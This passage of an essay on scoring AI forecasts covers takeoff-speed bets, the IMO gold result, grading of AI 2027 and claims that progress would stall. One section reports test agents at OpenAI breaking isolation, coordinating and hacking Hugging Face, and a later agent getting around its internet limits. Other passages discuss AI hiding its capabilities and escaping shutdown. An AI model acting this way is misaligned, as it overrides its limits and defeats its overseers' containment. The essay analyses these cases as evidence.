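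The argument is that the public will never agree on what the warning signs mean. People sometimes stretch this into a claim that there will be no evidence, but signs can be evidence even when people disagree about them. A forecaster can accept the argument and still write down which signs they expect.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also tentatively predicts that people will find it socially acceptable to say AGI is ten years away only when the signs are blatant, very soon before the end. By late 2025 the *AI 2027* team was publicly giving median dates within ten years and writing articles with its best-known critics. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the late 2030s, this part of the argument will look wrong.

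He also tells a story that his critics could use against him. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and one other named a high score on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which AI then scored 50% to 60%. The second panellist said AI wouldn't reach 80% to 90% in two years, and within months a new result had reached about 70%.

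Yudkowsky concludes that anyone whose model can rule things out ten years ahead should have some weaker, two-year predictions ready. That is a good rule, and Barnett and colleagues ask almost exactly the same of him. A theory that implies human extinction is almost certain should also yield some definite predictions about the next two years.

### A checklist

The standards and the dispute suggest nine things to ask of anyone who forecasts a surprise:

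1. Which measured series will break?
2. In which direction, and by how much?
3. By what date?
4. What will cause it?
5. What should we see beforehand, if the cause is real?
6. What observation would count against the forecast?
7. Who expects something different, and what do they expect?
8. How often have comparable breaks happened?
9. Who, other than the forecaster, will decide whether it came true?

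A forecast can be testable without being believable. "An AI will escape on 3 March 2029, because of the position of Saturn" is easy to check, but the cause is absurd. The questions about cause, precursors and comparable cases help us judge whether we have any reason to believe a forecast before its date arrives.

The three running examples all fail most of the list in their usual form, but each can be rewritten.

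"AI will suddenly escape human control" could become "By the end of 2030, an AI system will have kept running for 30 days after its developer tried to shut it down." "AI progress will hit a wall" could become "Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, the longest 50% time horizon on a fixed set of METR's tasks will not double." "An unforeseen discovery will remove the danger" could become "By the end of 2029, because of a new method, two successive generations of leading models will have disobeyed an order to stop in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs."

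| | Escape | Wall | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Systems trained to finish tasks resist being stopped, and learn to run on computers their developer doesn't control | Data, chips or electricity run short | Unknown |
| Precursors | Developers take longer to regain control after each comparable failure | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Researchers can tell from a model's internal workings when it is about to disobey |
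| Counts against it | Models resist shutdown less often for two generations while their capability keeps rising | The horizon grows at least 3.6-fold, its yearly rate since 2019 | Methods that work on one generation fail on the next |
| What a rival expects | Safety fixes carry over to stronger models | Growth of about 6.9-fold, the yearly rate since 2023 | Failures return in new forms |
| Comparable cases | No permanent escapes, but the systems so far were weaker | Sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of 38 technologies, including accelerations | Large jumps in 12 of the same 38, which researchers chose because jumps seemed likely |
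| Who decides | An outside evaluator with access to the developer's records | METR | Testers who keep their tests secret from developers |

The rewritten escape claim is much weaker than the book's and deliberately describes an event that leaves people alive to score it. If it came true, it would support the view that people can lose control of an AI, but not the further claim that such an AI would kill everyone. The forecast needs a probability as well as a date, because if 2030 passed without such an escape, a forecaster who had given it a 90% chance would have to change their mind a great deal, while one who had given it 10% would hardly have to change theirs.

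The wall claim is the most testable. The data series it depends on already exists, the rival forecasts are far apart, and the result will be known within a year. Growth of between two and 3.6 times would be a slowdown but not a wall, and the forecasters should agree in advance to call that a draw. They should also cancel the forecast if the tests no longer contain enough tasks that the best models fail.

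Someone who predicts rescue by an unforeseen discovery can't say what the discovery will be, only what it would achieve. Checking the result would take about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, at the usual 5% level, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The claim is now testable, but without a cause or a good base rate there is little reason to give it a high probability. The same would be true of a forecast of doom that relied on an unforeseen way for AI to kill everyone.

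### Bets, sealed forecasts and conditional questions

To bet on a forecast, people must agree on a date, a measure and a judge. The usual kind of bet doesn't work for extinction, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. The solution is to pay the pessimist first. In the comments under the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, two readers discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay the pessimist in 2026, and the pessimist would repay a larger sum in about 2035 if the world was still normal.

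The sceptic calculated that his money would grow to 1.92 times the original sum if he invested it at 7.5% a year for nine years. He also allowed for a 25% chance that the pessimist wouldn't pay, which raised the repayment he needed to 2.56 times the original sum. A pessimist who can also earn 7.5% and intends to pay would expect to gain from the bet only if they think the chance of catastrophe by then is above 25%. Someone who announces a 50% chance and refuses the bet may have other reasons, such as not wanting a debt, but it is worth asking why they refused.

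Such a bet mostly tests whether people believe their own numbers. It is weak evidence about who is right, since one quiet decade is compatible with both views, and much of the gap between their odds only covers the risk of not getting paid.

Sealed forecasts help when publishing a prediction would change the outcome. A researcher who expects a new model to fail in a particular way might not want its developer to patch that failure before the test. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the prediction, as Sornette's group did with its bubble forecasts, and reveal the prediction later. But they must also announce how many predictions they have sealed and reveal them all. Otherwise, someone could seal all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions and reveal only the correct set.

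Conditional questions keep forecasters from losing points when a government acts on their warnings. For example, "If no country has passed a law limiting AI training by 2029, will a system escape?" is scored only if no such law has passed by then.

The organisers should choose questions on which the two sides disagree. These can be hard to find, since the most and least worried participants in the persuasion tournament gave similar answers about the near future. Suppose the question is whether, if METR measures a time horizon of over a month before 2030, the best models will disobey an order to stop in more than 1% of runs on an agreed test. If both sides say 60%, the result won't help us choose between them. If the pessimists say 70% and the optimists 20%, an observer who thought both views equally likely should give the pessimists' view a probability of 78% after a "yes" and 27% after a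 "no".

Three independent questions like this, all answered "yes", would raise the observer's confidence to about 98%. But questions about AI are seldom independent, and three tests of the same few models might provide little more evidence than one. It would be better to test models from different developers and generations, and to have both sides write down their answers before anyone runs the tests.

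## How have forecasts of breaks in AI fared?

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, did write down their answers in advance. In November 2021 they argued online about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually, and looked for a near-term question that they would answer differently. They settled on one about a mathematics competition for teenagers.

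### Sudden or gradual?

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's main forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. The forecast would be wrong if the economy went straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, and Christiano gave that kind of fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

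He reasoned that people who can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it, and the mediocre AI would already make money and attract attention.

Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on some measure and still have abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but the jump from 66 to 200 transforms society. Regulators might also keep useful AI off the market until much more dangerous AI exists, and a system with the goal of taking over might hide how capable it was.

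He also thought the underlying progress might jump, as it did between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so easy improvements to that ability remained. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would make any easy change that helped.

The dispute matters for safety because a gradual takeoff would give people years of obvious warning signs, and weaker systems to practise on. But it was hard to test, because both Yudkowsky and Christiano would predict the next few years by extending current trends. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the world began to end, and Christiano expected smooth growth all the way, so a few ordinary years would favour neither view.

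### The olympiad odds

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) try to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave his and Yudkowsky's odds on what AI would achieve at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |
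| AI wins only silver or bronze | About 20%, a rough guess | No figure |

Christiano had put gold below 4% until he looked up past problems and medal thresholds.

Yudkowsky gave a gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so an observer who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should be 67% confident in Yudkowsky after a gold. Without one, confidence in Christiano would have risen only to 52%, because the chances they gave to that outcome, 84% and 92%, were close. Christiano called a gold "1 bit of epistemic credit" for Yudkowsky, meaning a doubling of the odds. He later added that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, so it would be reasonable to update less.

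AI reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. The olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, graded by three former medallists. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and according to a comment under the bet, Christiano confirmed the result.

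However, no AI solved the hardest problem as Christiano defined it, though one came close. He had given a 4% chance that one would. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants fully solved. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano gets no credit against Yudkowsky for this forecast, because Yudkowsky never gave odds on the event.

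### What the gold medal shows

Luck contributed to the gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a coach's difficulty ratings, which put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American competition that spring. Epoch AI concludes that the medal mostly showed better reliability, since the models got one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

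That doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's point, because Epoch compares the result with what people knew in June 2025, while the bet concerns what they expected in 2021. Christiano also thought an easy set of problems was one way he might lose. In the comments under his post, he noted that AI would get four attempts and could win gold in a lucky year.

The medal was not a complete surprise either, because Google's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, after two to three days of computing. The gain of seven points looks like steady progress, but it looks like crossing a threshold when described as going from silver to gold.

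The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had said a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. But in the same post he wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He also wrote that it had little bearing on extrapolating trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

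The second judgement has held up better. An isolated breakthrough in theorem proving would have been good evidence for sudden jumps. The models that won gold were general language models with more training and computing time, and they followed an earlier silver-medal result. A gradualist would have expected about this progression, though not so soon.

The enormous investment in AI before any takeoff is also slight evidence for Christiano's view, since he expected AI to make a lot of money before it became transformative. Yudkowsky's view implied little about investment. But world output hasn't doubled in four years, let alone in one, so the main forecast is still untested.

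### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story. When its forecasters published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, that will count against them only a little. But the story contains many dated predictions, and people have begun to check them.

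One forecast was that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which they fix real software bugs. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on 29 September, and calls the forecast remarkably close. The 82% is generous because Anthropic ran several attempts per bug and selected among them. With one attempt per bug, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77%.

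In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's forecasters, graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated each quantity's pace relative to the scenario, so a change that took twice as long as predicted would score 50%. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The result depends on how one averages the predictions. The median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. This was sensible, because forecasters disagree more about what computing power will make possible than about how much of it there will be. Their average would be more convincing if someone else had set the weights before the results came in.

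If the whole scenario is stretched from its publication date by each of these figures, the dates move as follows.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 84% (median of individual predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 65% (the headline figure) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 58% (the lowest of the category averages) | April 2028 | January 2030 |

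Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got one of the worst grades, about 17%. In a comment at Second Thoughts, a newsletter, someone who appears to be one of the forecasters explained that they had mostly changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, including its starting value, and had compared the new estimate with their old, uncorrected forecast. A wrong starting value is still an error, and this one matters because the explosion in the scenario depends on the speed-up. The commenter also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

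Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions did well. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents spread faster than personal assistants. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies. It put the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters now see a gap of at most two months between the top American companies.

It also predicted that late 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may count against this, but users had partly provoked it. A commenter on the grading pointed out that nobody can score the claim that a model is "aligned" the way they score a benchmark.

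### A curve that reaches infinity

The predictions for 2025 mostly extended trends, but the catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on a break, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model used to predict when that break would happen.

The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of its two methods started from METR's measurements, but used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. That length started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double the first time. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

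On the second curve, the number of months needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

This never exceeds 45, however large n gets, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months from any starting point. The table ignores the model's other adjustments and uses a year of 2,000 working hours. The two targets are what two of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need to reach.

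| Start | Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting the accelerating curve with an AI that can do only 15 nanoseconds of human work, an absurdly low figure, delays the ten-year target by just eight months. When a Reddit user made the same change in the forecasters' code, it gave a median date of 2035 and a most likely date in 2026.

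An approximation can be useful even if it eventually breaks down, but titotal objected that the forecasters hadn't justified the 10% figure and had treated it as certain, although it largely determined the result. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some points, disagreed with others, and agreed to drop an argument about release dates after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. A revised version treated the 10% as uncertain, and in December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a substantially new model.

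We can't tell from the grading of 2025 which curve is right, because after one year the accelerating curve is only about 1.2 times as high as the constant one. It is 3.7 times as high after two years and about 155 times after three. Since a forecaster could be right about the first year on either curve, early success tests the model's most important assumption less than it tests the others.

Such sensitivity can also make forecasts too slow. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, who also helped to write *AI 2027*, found that her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

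The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. By August 2026, they had moved them slightly earlier and were somewhat more confident in their evidence, according to their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They have said that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to know whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions. It found three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading.

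### The wall

The opposite forecast, that progress would stall, has a longer history. Two of its best-known defenders are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. They have made several claims, some much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What would refute it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
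| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | He gave no measure or date | Capability has kept rising |
| LeCun, January 2022: a model trained only on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | A language model that gives the right answer | Chatbots soon did |
| Marcus, May 2022: at the end of 2029, AI will be able to do at most two of five listed tasks | AI that can do three of them | Still open |
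| Press reports, November 2024: training ever larger models on more text brings smaller gains | Large gains from that method alone | Partly supported |

Read as a forecast that AI would stop improving, Marcus's claim of 2022 was wrong, since METR's time horizons kept doubling.

But Marcus also argued that deep learning would remain unreliable and would need help from systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His complaint about reliability still holds, as OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks show. The olympiad results are mixed on whether deep learning needs symbolic help. Google's silver in 2024 came from systems that wrote proofs in formal languages, which a computer can check by explicit rules, but the Luong and Lockhart model won gold a year later working entirely in ordinary language.

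LeCun's table example was a proper forecast because it named something a text-trained model shouldn't be able to do. The forecast failed, which is evidence against the idea that text contains too little about the physical world. If a correct answer about a table doesn't prove the model understands tables, LeCun would need another test that a model without understanding would fail. His broader view, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, is still compatible with everything that has happened.

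The 2024 reports were only about pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They have held up better than most claims that AI progress had hit a wall. The grading of *AI 2027* cites outside analysts who think OpenAI built its later models on the same base model as GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. OpenAI credited its olympiad result to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and to giving the model more computing time while it works.

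So one series may have slowed while another kept growing, because companies changed how they improved their models. People who predicted diminishing returns from pre-training were at least partly right, but those who inferred that AI would stop improving had assumed that developers had no other way to improve it.

Marcus deserves credit for accepting terms on which he could lose. His list for 2029 includes cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. In December 2024 he also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

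Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI never stopped improving, so his victory would be weak evidence that AI had hit a wall.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most relevant evidence on the forecasts that AI would escape human control came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

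METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This is evidence of serious misbehaviour in pursuit of a narrow aim. The agents together crossed a boundary that any human employee would have recognised. But METR's finding includes no evidence that they wanted power for its own sake or meant to survive the test. "Seemed" is the right word, because investigators have to infer aims from what agents wrote and did.

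Yudkowsky's theory implies that training produces systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and the attack fits that. As with the earlier cases of cheating, though, other specialists also expected systems to exploit their scoring. The attack fits less well with the version of his story in which a hostile AI avoids attention until it can win, since hundreds of agents broke into a well-known company. He could answer that these agents weren't yet capable enough to plan that way. That answer is consistent with his theory, but it makes the attack a poor test of it.

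If takeoff is gradual, people will see alarming failures while they can still recover from them, and the attack was such a failure. In that respect, it favours Christiano's picture over a takeover without any warning. It doesn't show that the warnings will continue, or that people will act on them. The attack is little evidence for or against the theory of gradual disempowerment, because that theory concerns people handing over their roles voluntarily, and nobody had authorised the agents to carry out the attack.

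Barnett and colleagues expect developers to correct problems as they appear, and they can point out that OpenAI contained the agents and the damage was limited. They also claimed that the most plausible future risks would have direct precedents in existing systems, and there is now a precedent for large groups of agents acting together against their instructions.

But their view depends on the fixes lasting. OpenAI reported that on 20 September, after tightening its controls, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. This failure was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI caught it. Still, a second breach of containment within about ten weeks is more likely if fixes carry over poorly than if they carry over well.

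The attack wouldn't count as the permanent escape described in the checklist, because the agents didn't keep running for weeks after OpenAI tried to stop them, so that forecast remains unsettled. But the attack does provide evidence about one of the forecast's precursors, the time developers take to regain control. In July, a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. A permanent escape should become more probable if that delay grows in comparable incidents, and less probable if it shrinks.

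### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics often say that AI safety advocates have raised too many false alarms, because companies keep releasing models and no catastrophe has followed. A well-known example is GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 because it was concerned about misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning looks excessive in hindsight, but OpenAI was worried about harms such as fake news and spam, not extinction.

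Failed predictions that an AI catastrophe would happen by a given date are harder to find. One advocate of AI safety asked for examples on Twitter and received none. The search was small and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic, so it doesn't prove there are none. Still, the best-known warnings from 2023, including the open letter calling for a six-month pause, gave no date for a disaster. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that year that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

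In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky wrongly expected advanced nanotechnology by around 2010, and he thought it might well destroy humanity. He has since disowned much of what he wrote then. The failed forecast is a reason to give less weight to his intuitions about dates, which he now declines to provide. He has also said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, but since he said only "might", neither outcome would prove him wrong.

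The critics have a better case against some proposals for regulation. In 2023 one policy group proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, although companies had already released models above that level without disaster. Asking for caution isn't the same as predicting catastrophe, but if advocates set thresholds that systems pass harmlessly, people will reasonably trust the next threshold less.

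The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against someone who claimed only a small risk. An advocate who gives each new generation of AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe should expect an 82% chance that ten generations pass without one. This advocate differs from the boy who cried wolf, whom the villagers were right to stop believing because he said a wolf was there when it wasn't.

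### Past apocalypses that didn't come

A wider version of the charge is that forecasts of AI catastrophe are the latest in a long list of failed prophecies. Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, starts the list after the First World War, when politicians and writers came to believe that the next great war would end civilisation. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that it would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. The Second World War, fought with bombers and even worse weapons, killed about 7% of Europe's population. Landau-Taylor estimates that this was about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets.

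People then feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence each time. Intellectuals show that something would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, popularisers claim that this will happen soon, and after 20 or 30 years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is to infer "soon" from "possible", and that people who forecast AI catastrophe are making it again.

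That is a useful warning about how such stories spread, but the list is weak as a base rate. If we count war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, resources, pollution and warming as six failed apocalypses, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance that the next one will be real. If we split nuclear weapons into blast, fallout and winter, the list has eight entries and the chance falls to 1 in 10. Both figures are higher than the 6% chance that the median expert in the persuasion tournament gave to extinction from all causes by 2100. The 1 in 8 is not a serious estimate, but it shows that six cases can rule out very little.

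The entries also failed for different reasons. In *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted when famines would come, and he was wrong. Pollution became less dangerous partly because governments made factories clean up, as Palladium itself says, so the people who warned about it may have helped prevent the harm. Nuclear war hasn't happened yet, but that doesn't show it would be harmless. The essay also dismisses nuclear winter too quickly. Some of its criticisms of the early models are fair, but climate scientists still publish work on nuclear winter, including a 2022 estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

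The list is also biased by the observer selection effect, so a fairer one would include disasters that left survivors. For example, people who warned of terrible new weapons before 1939 correctly predicted that cities would be bombed, although they were wrong that civilisation would end.

Someone could easily make a more frightening list by choosing cases in which a more capable species or a better-armed society met a weaker one, many of which ended badly for the weaker side. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". Christiano's side cites the Industrial Revolution, Yudkowsky's cites the arrival of humans, and neither can win because the other can always answer with another comparison.

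To break the tie, a critic would have to identify what prevented the earlier predicted apocalypses and show that it applies to AI. Pollution did not cause one because factories stayed where they were while governments worked out what to do about them. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether AI systems will also stay put. Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918 and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.
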